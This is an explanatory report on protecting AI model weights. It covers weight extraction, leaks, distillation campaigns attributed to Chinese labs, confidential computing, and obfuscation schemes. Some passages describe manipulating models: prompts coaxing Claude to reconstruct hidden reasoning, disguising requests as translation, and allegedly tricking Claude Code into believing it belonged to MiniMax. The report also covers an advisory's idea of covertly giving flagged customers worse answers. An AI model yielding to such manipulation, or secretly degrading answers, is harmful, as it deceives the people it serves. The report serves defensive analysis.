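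The most complete recovery of weights came in December 2026, when Zheng, Chen and Dong published *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. A language model is a stack of similar blocks, each combining attention with a second network that processes the result. The researchers recovered all the effective weights of one block, meaning a set that does the same job as the originals. They succeeded in all 72 runs, on blocks of up to 1.05 million parameters. In the 16-bit formats that AI models commonly use, the copy's output differed from the original's by less than 1%.

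Unlike an API customer, their attacker knows the block's design, can feed it any numbers instead of whole tokens, and sees the numbers it produces. The blocks had random weights instead of trained ones. K3 has 93 layers and about 2.7 million times as many parameters as the largest block in the test, and its API doesn't let customers send numbers into a single layer or read them out. A November 2026 method by Zheng and colleagues handles several layers, but it works on small artificial models and needs even more detailed output, calculated with far more precision than any commercial service uses.

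These obstacles may not last. Within a year, published methods went from recovering the weights of a single attention head to recovering those of a full block, and Zheng and colleagues report that AI models helped them with proofs and programming. But an attack on a frontier model would need a huge amount of data. For their largest block, Zheng and colleagues used about 65 output numbers per parameter. At that rate, copying a closed model of K3's size through an API that returned 20 scores per token would take about 9 trillion tokens. At K3's price of $15 per million tokens, that would cost about $137 million, more than the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4. A customer who wants a copy would do far better to train another model on the original's answers, which reproduces much of its behaviour without recovering any of its weights.

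## Leaked weights and models copied through their answers

Weights have leaked several times. Either an intruder found the files on a company's systems or someone passed on a copy the developer had given out, so nobody had to work the weights out from a model's answers.

### Three leaks

NovelAI, an American company, sells subscriptions to a writing assistant and an image generator, which it made by training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, on anime-style pictures. In October 2022, within days of the image generator's launch, an intruder got into the company's code repositories, and the source code and weights soon appeared on BitTorrent. Hobbyists already had free software for running Stable Diffusion on gaming graphics cards, so they could use the files immediately. They blended NovelAI's weights with those of other models, and the merged models circulated for years. NovelAI stayed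 in business and went on to sell newer models.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to academics and other researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The four sizes of LLaMA had about 118 billion parameters in total, which take up 236 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but by then many people had copies.

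Within days the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a program that ran a quantized LLaMA on a laptop. The GGUF file format comes from that project. In June US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of misuse. Meta published the next version, Llama 2, in July and let most businesses use it too.

The third leak came from a customer. In January 2024 an account called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model with 70 billion parameters to Hugging Face, and users noticed that it wrote like Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. Mensch didn't insist that Hugging Face remove the files, and suggested that the uploader might credit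 Mistral.

The leaked copy of Miqu was quantized, which made it easier to run at home but harder to improve. Users converted it back to 16 bits to train it further, though this couldn't restore the precision that quantization had removed. Mensch said the copy also had a watermark, but he didn't say whether that was how Mistral traced the leak.

Meta and Mistral had both given files to outsiders, so their leaks are better evidence of how little an agreement with the recipient can do than of how well companies protect weights kept on their own servers. NovelAI's case is closer to the theft that frontier developers worry about, but NovelAI was a small company with a small model.

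### Break-ins that did not reach the weights

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet, the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude were exposed. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

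The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. Such a device could capture ideas discussed in the room but is poorly suited to copying terabytes of weights.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes an earlier case, in which the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The trade secrets covered Google's chips and the software that connects them into large systems, information that would help a competitor train its own models.

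As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. This is fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen and published such weights, because thousands of people would have downloaded the files and compared their answers with the original model's, as they did with Miqu. It is much weaker evidence against a theft by someone who kept the weights private, since a government could run a stolen model on its own servers for years without outsiders noticing.

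Companies don't always disclose intrusions. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public learned of the intrusion only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. California's SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so other thefts could remain undisclosed. Thefts by states are even less likely to become known, as RAND's experts warned.

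According to Anthropic and the US government, several Chinese AI companies have gone to great trouble to collect Claude's answers. They would have less reason to do this if they already had its weights. This is slight, indirect evidence that they don't have them, though it can't rule out a theft by somebody else.

### How distillation works

Distillation is an ordinary training method in which one model, the student, learns from the answers of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Someone who wants to distil another company's model can do it in four steps:

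1. Write a large number of prompts that call for the skill they want, such as fixing errors in programs.
2. Send the prompts to the teacher and save the answers.
3. Discard bad answers, for instance by running the corrected programs to see whether they work.
4. Train the student to produce the remaining answers when it gets the same prompts.

The last step works like other training on text. The student sees the prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and gives a probability for each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual token more likely. For each token it tries to reduce the quantity

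loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

The loss is 2.3 if the student gave the right token a probability of 10%, and 0.22 if it gave 80%. After millions of adjustments to reduce this loss, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even for prompts that weren't in the training data.

The student ends up with different weights from the teacher's and may have a completely different design. Training it requires accelerators and a capable model to start from. Distillation therefore saves less work than stealing weights, but it needs no break-in and produces a model that its owner can publish or sell.

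The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts at problems, and the training program reinforces whatever earned a good grade. The advantage is that the student gets feedback on its own mistakes, which may be quite different from those a stronger model would make.

Keeping the weights on a server can't prevent any of this, because the student learns from the answers, which the company sells. Egress limits don't help much either. If someone collected 150 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, the total would be 150 billion tokens, less than DeepSeek's service generated in one day in 2025. A limit that allowed a large service to operate would easily let that through. At $25 per million tokens, the price of recent Claude Opus models, the answers would cost about $3.8 million. Long prompts would raise the cost, while subscriptions or discounted access could make it much lower. It would still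 cost far less than recovering the exact weights from a model's scores, if that were possible at all.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of getting around this restriction to train their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

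| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents that use tools and computers, programming, data analysis and the interpretation of images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, and the use of tools |

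The companies reached Claude through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

A single request often looked harmless. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, as many honest customers might. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

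Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and details of the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

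Anthropic's announcement describes this evidence but doesn't include records that an outsider could check. Anthropic also had a political interest in the accusation, since it used the announcement to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

Other American developers made similar reports. In a letter to a congressional committee, OpenAI said it had seen DeepSeek trying to distil its models through "new, obfuscated methods" (Defense One, 2026). Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* also reports OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the answers automatically and disguised where their requests came from. Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. These reports make it unlikely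 that the companies invented the accusations together, though all of them compete with the accused.

By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes new campaigns. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, puts the total at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Anthropic attributed about three quarters of the exchanges to Alibaba. It also named Moonshot, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), which counts seven Chinese labs in all.

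The Alibaba campaign ran from May to July and involved 151 million exchanges. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, it peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If the accounts shared the work evenly, each sent about 850 requests on the peak day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A programmer running several AI agents could plausibly send that many, so a company couldn't identify an account that was copying the model from the number of requests alone.

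### The US government's accusations

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, sent federal agency heads a memo about distillation. He accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks to copy American models, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The memo named no companies. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American developers and help them build defences, which Lawfare found underwhelming. The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill that would go further by creating a public list of offenders and authorising sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

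In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of drawing on Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3 and of building an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale. Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, joked that the company must have set a world record. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes him as saying that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which left 15 days for research, distillation, training and release.

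Xia's dates leave out Fable's first release, on 9 June, three days before Anthropic withdrew it. Someone could have collected answers during those three days and used them over the next month. But a month is too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, so Fable can't have been the source of most of K3's knowledge. Its answers could still have served as examples for the last stages of training, which take much less time. Xia's reply is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot copied Fable wholesale, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers.

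Independent researchers also complained that the US government had given no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). The Chinese government insisted that China's AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

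On 8 September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a more detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA is responsible for the security of civilian computer networks. The three agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of how these companies developed models.

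The NSA, CISA and FBI list the models each company allegedly used. They say Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 for K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into believing it was a MiniMax product. They also criticize DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 because it omits the cost of distilled data, though DeepSeek had presented the figure as the cost of the final training run only. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offered no independent estimate.

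Some details can't be right as written. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, but not within the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These problems are a reason not to rely on every entry in the lists, but they don't disprove the main accusation, which fits what the companies reported.

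The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but, as SecureWorld points out, they presented no direct evidence that it ordered or coordinated them. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

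### Whether it counts as theft

Distillation breaks the terms of service of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but its legal status is otherwise unclear. The distiller never takes a file, and Just Security calls it a novel question whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. It suggests that charges for unauthorised access might fit better because the distillers used fraudulent accounts, though American prosecutors would struggle to reach anyone in China. It therefore recommends trade restrictions, then sanctions if the campaigns continue.

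Critics also find the complaint hypocritical, because AI companies trained their models on text that other people wrote, often without asking. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The criticism affects how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it has no bearing on whether distillation works.

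### How much ability a student can acquire

In an influential early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of answers from ChatGPT and similar sources. People who compared the results rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had hardly improved on tests of knowledge and programming. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure but not its factual knowledge.

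The students did improve at narrow skills, such as answering a particular kind of factual question, when the researchers trained them on ChatGPT's answers to questions of that kind. The researchers concluded that matching ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks would take an enormous amount of data, and that developers would do better to start from a stronger model.

Developers have since done both. Reasoning models also gave them better training material, because these models write out their work and a student model can learn from every step. The table shows scores from three 2025 studies on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult mathematics questions for school students. Each study used Alibaba's Qwen models as the student models.

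| Study | Student and training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues) | 32 billion parameters, before distillation | 27% |
| *s1* | The same model after 1,000 worked solutions from Google's Gemini | 50% |
| DeepSeek's report on R1 | 32 billion parameters, trained by trial and error without a teacher | 47% |
| DeepSeek's report on R1 | The same size, trained on 800,000 examples prepared with R1 | 73% |
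| Alibaba's report on Qwen3 | 8 billion parameters, trained on a teacher's finished answers | 55% |
| Alibaba's report on Qwen3 | The same model, then corrected by the teacher on its own attempts | 74% |

The *s1* result is the most relevant to closed models, since the researchers didn't own Gemini and used only its answers and the reasoning that Google displayed at the time. The gain from 27% to 50% means seven more questions answered correctly, which is a lot for 1,000 examples. The examples probably taught the student to use what it already knew by working for longer and checking its results, and taught it little new mathematics. A weaker student would have had less knowledge to use.

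DeepSeek and Alibaba had an advantage over a company that distils a competitor's model, because they owned their teachers. Alibaba's teacher supplied scores for all the possible next tokens, which APIs for closed models don't provide. Microsoft researchers have since developed a version of distillation that needs only the teacher's text. They train another model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and reward the student when that model fails. But they measured success mainly by having an AI model pick the better chat answers, so style may again have skewed the results.

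These studies show that distillation can transfer more than style, at least in mathematics, where wrong answers are easy to spot and discard. They don't show how much of K3's or DeepSeek's ability comes from American models. Anthropic says Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on distillation. Just Security strongly favours sanctions but accepts that the gain from any one distillation campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably varies a lot.

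The number of exchanges is a bad measure of how much a company gains from distillation. In Anthropic's February figures, DeepSeek had about 1% as many exchanges as MiniMax, yet TechInformed notes that both companies were in the top 15 of the same model ranking. Perhaps DeepSeek used its exchanges more efficiently, got most of its data from OpenAI, or didn't depend much on distillation. Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects, so the true proportions may also be different.

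Kratsios told federal agencies that models built on distillation rest on "fragile foundations" and may not stay reliable as defences improve. K3 doesn't look especially fragile. It scored higher than Fable 5 on tests by Cloutier and colleagues, and a model that only imitated another would rarely outscore it. But open models fall further behind on private tests than on public ones, as one would expect if their developers had copied particular skills more successfully than general ability.

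A direct test would be to train K3 with and without the disputed data and compare the results, which only Moonshot could do. Without that test, the most plausible view is that distillation gives a competent developer a useful shortcut in the later stages of training, especially for programming and tool use. It can't replace the earlier stages or the design work that made K3 cheap to run.

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, which would weaken the safety reason for withholding weights. The classifiers that run alongside Claude don't carry over, because they aren't part of its answers. A distilled model could learn to refuse if the distiller kept Claude's refusals in the training data, but someone who wants a capable model has a reason to remove them.

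### Hiding the reasoning

Because written reasoning is good training material, companies with closed models now hide most of it. OpenAI has done so since it released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Claude usually shows a summary. A distiller can still train on the summary and the final answer, but loses many of the intermediate steps.

Distillers have tried to recover the hidden reasoning steps. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out. The result may not match the reasoning Claude used, but it can still be a good worked solution. In another campaign, according to Сизов, the distillers disguised a request for these steps as a translation job.

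Software flaws can also expose a model's reasoning. In October 2026 the security company Xint reported a problem with compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that a model can continue it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI's version let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. Xint thought this could make distillation cheaper. A company that wants to keep reasoning secret has to protect it in every feature that stores it or passes it on, and long-running agents need many such features.

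Because of this secrecy, ordinary customers can't follow the full reasoning behind an answer, which makes mistakes harder to find. They usually still pay for the hidden tokens. Researchers who study how models reason also have less material to study, unless they use open-weight models or get special access.

### Checking who the customers are

Companies can make fraudulent accounts harder to open. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups because resellers often abused them. These accounts exist to help people with little money or unusual needs, who now have more to prove before they can use Claude. The checks also do little against a reseller that buys access through real people or companies.

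Developers can also look for unusual use. NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would need. Software can compare accounts to find groups that share payment details or send similar prompts at the same time. Distillers respond by spreading their requests over several cloud providers, so the agencies want the providers to share what they see. SecureWorld notes that competing companies have no established way to do this, and that the agencies didn't say who should organise it or what legal protection participants would have.

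Detection also makes mistakes, and because distillers are rare, even a low error rate can flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 3,500 of them fraudulent accounts used for distillation, and its software catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag 3,150 fraudulent accounts and almost 10,000 honest ones, so about three out of four flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. Companies can reduce the error by combining several signals, but a large business or a research group testing models may resemble a distiller in most of them.

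### Giving suspects worse answers

In their most controversial recommendation, the NSA, CISA and FBI suggest that companies keep a flagged account open but subtly change its answers to make them less useful for training. According to SecureWorld, a company might reduce the depth of reasoning, take a different but correct route to the answer, or vary the style. The company wouldn't tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew would switch to another account, but the agencies want it to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

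An honest customer would be harmed little if the model reached the correct answer by a different route, but shallower reasoning could make the answer wrong. The Next Web objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and can't find out. Now that the advisory has made the idea public, heavy users may also wonder whether a bad answer was an ordinary error or a deliberate change.

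Distillers may be more likely to notice than customers flagged by mistake. The agencies say that the campaigns include systems for checking the quality of answers, and an operation with thousands of accounts can send the same prompt through several of them and compare the results, which a small business with one account can't do. Closing the account after a warning and a chance to appeal would be fairer, though it would also tell the distiller that the account had been flagged.

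A developer that had published its weights could use none of these measures. A distiller could then run the teacher privately, read all of its reasoning and use its scores for every possible token. Keeping a model on company servers therefore makes distillation slower and more expensive, and gives the developer a chance to notice it. To prevent distillation altogether, the developer would have to stop selling answers to anyone it didn't trust. Anthropic comes close to this with Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use, but restricting the models that earn most of a company's revenue would be expensive.

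## Running protected weights on machines the company does not control

A developer that lets customers run a closed model on their own machines has to stop them from reading or copying the weights. App developers have been trying to do this on phones for years, with much smaller models.

### Models on phones and in browsers

For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 that ran AI models on the phone, for tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards. In 602 of them (41%), the models were not encrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy the models.

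The other apps encrypted their models. The researchers ran protected apps on their own phones, searched the memory for the decrypted models, and recovered them from 66% of the apps. That figure probably covers only the apps they tested this way, since they also say that the 18 different models they recovered affect 347 apps, or 43% of all protected apps. One model can affect many apps because developers often license the same one from a specialist company. The most widely shared encrypted model was in 81 apps.

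Sun and colleagues deliberately used simple tools, so a skilled attacker might do better, but extraction still takes work. In the research review *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain that an attacker must get the app to load the model, which may require an account, and then recognise the model's format in memory. They consider ordinary encryption highly effective against people who want to copy models from thousands of apps at once. In another review, *SoK*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) agree that unusual encryption and software make theft much harder. These obstacles would matter less for a frontier model, because a thief would have good reason to spend months on it and need to succeed only once.

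Google has put the weights of a closed language model, Gemini Nano, on ordinary computers. An anonymous user copied the weights of this model, the smallest Gemini, from a test version of the Chrome browser and posted them on Hugging Face under the title *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*. The user's instructions for running the model require only free software from Google and include no decryption step.

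Google continued to distribute the model, and by May 2026 Chrome was downloading a Gemini Nano file of several gigabytes to desktop computers by default, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). Google said the model powers features such as scam detection without sending users' data to the cloud. Google also gives away small Gemma models, so a competitor would probably gain little from a copy of Gemini Nano. The company can accept losing control of these weights, which it couldn't do with its largest models.

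### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but software has to decrypt the weights before a chip can calculate with them. Nayan and colleagues point out that a readable copy eventually reaches memory, however many times the developer has encrypted the model. The owner of a phone or computer can usually inspect that memory or replace the operating system. Sun and colleagues built a tool that recovered even models with three layers of encryption.

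Homomorphic encryption would keep the weights encrypted while the model runs by calculating directly with encrypted numbers, but it is still far too slow for large models. A more practical approach is to decrypt the weights in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine that its owner can't inspect. Many phones have such an environment.

On phones, these areas usually have little memory and can't easily use the graphics chip, so large models either don't fit or run too slowly. *TZ-LLM* (2025) proposes a way to run a language model inside the protected area of Arm-based phones. One of its examples is an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, whose weights alone would fill the memory of an iPhone 16 Pro. Data-centre machines have far more memory, and their newer accelerators have their own protected areas.

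### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is the use of such protected areas on servers. A developer could use it to send a closed model to a customer in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer, but keeps the key.
2. The customer's server starts the approved software in a protected area. The processor encrypts this area's memory and stops the operating system and the administrator from reading it.
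3. The processor and the accelerator produce reports on their own state and on the software in the protected area, including a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the software. They sign the reports with secret keys that are tied to the hardware. This is called attestation.
4. The developer's computer checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can read.
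5. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and passes them over an encrypted connection to the accelerator, which decrypts them again and keeps them in its own memory.

The customer can then send requests and turn the machine off, but has no ordinary way to read the weights. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it has flaws. If the approved program had a fault that let users read its memory, it would still pass attestation.

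Accelerators also protect their memory less thoroughly than processors do. According to Jain and colleagues, an accelerator controls who may read its memory but doesn't encrypt the contents, because decrypting the weights on every pass would take too long. Someone who could read the memory chips directly would get usable weights. Reading them this way is difficult because the memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor cores, but it may be possible.

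Every machine that handles the weights needs this protection, because a single unprotected machine would expose its share of them. The largest protected unit that Jain and colleagues describe is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, so one rack is enough. A system that spans several racks would need some other way to encrypt the traffic between them.

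Jain and colleagues put the delay from confidential computing at roughly 10% to 20%, based on earlier studies. One of these, *Confidential LLM Inference* by Marcin Chrapek and colleagues (2025), found a smaller effect on Nvidia's H100, which produced 4% to 8% fewer tokens per second. The loss shrank with larger batches and longer prompts. The extra work comes mainly from moving data between the processor and the accelerator, and the weights are moved only once.

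Losing 8% of a machine's output raises the cost of each token by about 9%. A customer with a private machine may lose much more by leaving it idle at night. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential computing, though its security is more doubtful.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

In October 2025 two groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat the processor-side protection. Both groups placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The attacks also required control of the operating system, which a server's owner has.

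The first attack, Battering RAM, came from Belgian and British researchers. They built a board for about $50 that worked with DDR4, an older type of memory. The board secretly redirected the processor to different memory addresses, which let the researchers read protected data on Intel processors and defeat attestation on AMD ones.

The second attack, TEE.fail, works on DDR5, the type of memory in newer servers. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the equipment for less than $1,000. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. By watching for repetitions, the researchers recovered secret keys, including some that sign attestation reports.

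Someone with one of these keys could sign a false report, and the developer would then send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The researchers showed that such reports also undermine confidential computing on Nvidia accelerators, which depends on the processor to protect the software that controls them. Neither group stole the weights of a commercial language model, but a false report could be enough to expose them if the developer relied on attestation alone.

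Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these products to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable in a cloud company's data centre, where guards and locked doors keep customers away from the machines, but it is a serious gap when the customer owns the building, because the developer is then trying to protect the weights from someone with physical access. Future processors could close the gap by encrypting the same data differently each time, though this would take extra memory and time.

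### Disguising the weights

Some researchers have tried to protect models on devices whose secure area is too small to hold them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that half of the proposed defences dealt with threats to intellectual property, such as model theft. Several schemes run the heavy calculation on the device's ordinary graphics chip without exposing the real weights to it.

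Suppose a weight is 5 and the input is 3. The secure area adds a secret number, 2, to the weight and gives the result to the graphics chip, which calculates 3 × 7 = 21. The secure area then subtracts 3 × 2 = 6 to get the correct answer, 15. The same method works for a whole table of weights:

X × (W + R) − X × R = X × W

- X is the input.
- W is the table of real weights.
- R is the secret mask, a table of the same size.

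If every number in R is random, the mask hides W well, but calculating X × R takes as much work as the original multiplication, so the secure area saves no work by handing that multiplication off. For a table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, calculating X × R takes about 67 million multiplications per token.

Practical schemes therefore use simpler masks. One kind is the product of two narrow tables, such as 8,192 × 16 and 16 × 8,192. The secure area can multiply the input by one and then the other, which takes 262,144 multiplications, 256 times fewer than a full 8,192 × 8,192 table would need. Other schemes shuffle the columns of W, multiply each column by a secret number or change a few scattered weights.

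These shortcuts leave patterns that an attacker can use. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that works against several published schemes when the private model was made by training a public model further. The attacker compares the disguised weights with the public ones and combines several versions of the disguised weights that have different masks. A little more training on the private model's answers then repairs most of the remaining errors.

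The researchers obtained close substitutes for the protected models, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters. They also designed stronger masks, which on average reduced the substitutes' accuracy to about what an attacker could reach without seeing any weights. But they tested these masks only against the original attack, not one adapted to them, and they don't claim the masks are secure in general.

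The attack can't be used in the same way on a frontier model that its developer trained from scratch, because there is no public original to compare it with. This is only limited reassurance, because earlier schemes also withstood the attacks their designers tried, and were then defeated by a later attack that targeted a different pattern. A developer would take a large risk by relying on masks alone to protect weights that it can never recall.

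### CloakLM and Talaria

Two other schemes from 2026 are for models in the cloud, so they don't give customers the weights. CloakLM, by Jain and colleagues, protects weights on accelerators that a developer rents. It is meant to stop outsiders, such as another customer on the same network or someone who taps the connection to the accelerator. The developer still has to trust the operating system and software on the computer that runs the model.

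Software normally stores a model's layers in order and in long unbroken stretches, so the model is easy to reassemble from a raw copy of the memory. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights in 2 MB pieces. It also fills the connection with meaningless traffic to slow down copying.

The researchers reassembled up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without this protection, but couldn't reassemble even 64 MB in the same time with it. Those 64 MB consist of only 32 pieces, but there are about 2.6 × 10^35 ways to order them, too many to try. A better attacker might use patterns in the weights to work out which pieces belong together. Jain and colleagues accept that attackers may find ways around the scheme.

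The extra traffic helps less, since it only raised the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes. CloakLM didn't measurably slow the models while they answered requests, but it added 9 seconds to the loading time of a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 seconds for one with 30 billion. The researchers simulated tapping the connection and didn't build the equipment for it.

CloakLM is therefore a low-overhead extra precaution on rented machines, but it wouldn't work on a customer's own server, because the customer would control the operating system and could look up where each piece was.

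A common reason for wanting a model on site is to keep data private. Talaria, described in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), keeps the weights on the provider's accelerators and hides the customer's text. The customer's protected virtual machine, in the same cloud, does all the steps that don't need the weights. For the other steps, it adds a secret mask to the model's internal state and sends the result to the accelerators.

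The virtual machine then has to remove the mask's effect without knowing the weights. During setup it sends the provider some rows of random numbers, and the provider returns them multiplied by the weights. The virtual machine makes each mask by mixing the original rows in new, secret proportions. It then mixes the returned rows in the same proportions to get the amount to subtract.

Huang and colleagues tested Talaria with models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models' answers were identical, and an attack that had recovered more than 97.5% of the tokens recovered an average of only 1.34% of prompt tokens. But the masks may be weaker than these results suggest. If the internal state is the two numbers 5 and 3, and the only random row is (1, 1), every mask adds the same amount to both numbers, so the provider can still see that they differ by 2.

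Using more rows would reveal less about the text. But if there were as many independent rows as numbers in the state, the customer could calculate the weights from what the provider returned. The scheme must therefore use fewer rows, which leaves some information about the text exposed. The attacks in the tests may not have used that information.

The masks alone don't protect the weights, because the virtual machine has access to the real input and result of each multiplication, and enough of these pairs could be used to calculate the weights. Talaria prevents this by using attestation to check that the machine runs only approved software, which the customer can't use to collect the pairs. The machine is in the provider's data centre, so the customer can't physically attack its memory, but the provider could.

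Talaria also gives up some of the savings from sharing, because each customer's prompt has to go through a separate virtual machine and the provider can't process prompts from several customers together. In the test, it was faster than the other designs with protected virtual machines, and its advantage grew with the number of customers. It assumes that both sides follow the rules even if they try to learn each other's secrets, so it doesn't protect against a provider that tampers with the process.

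### Closed models on customers' premises

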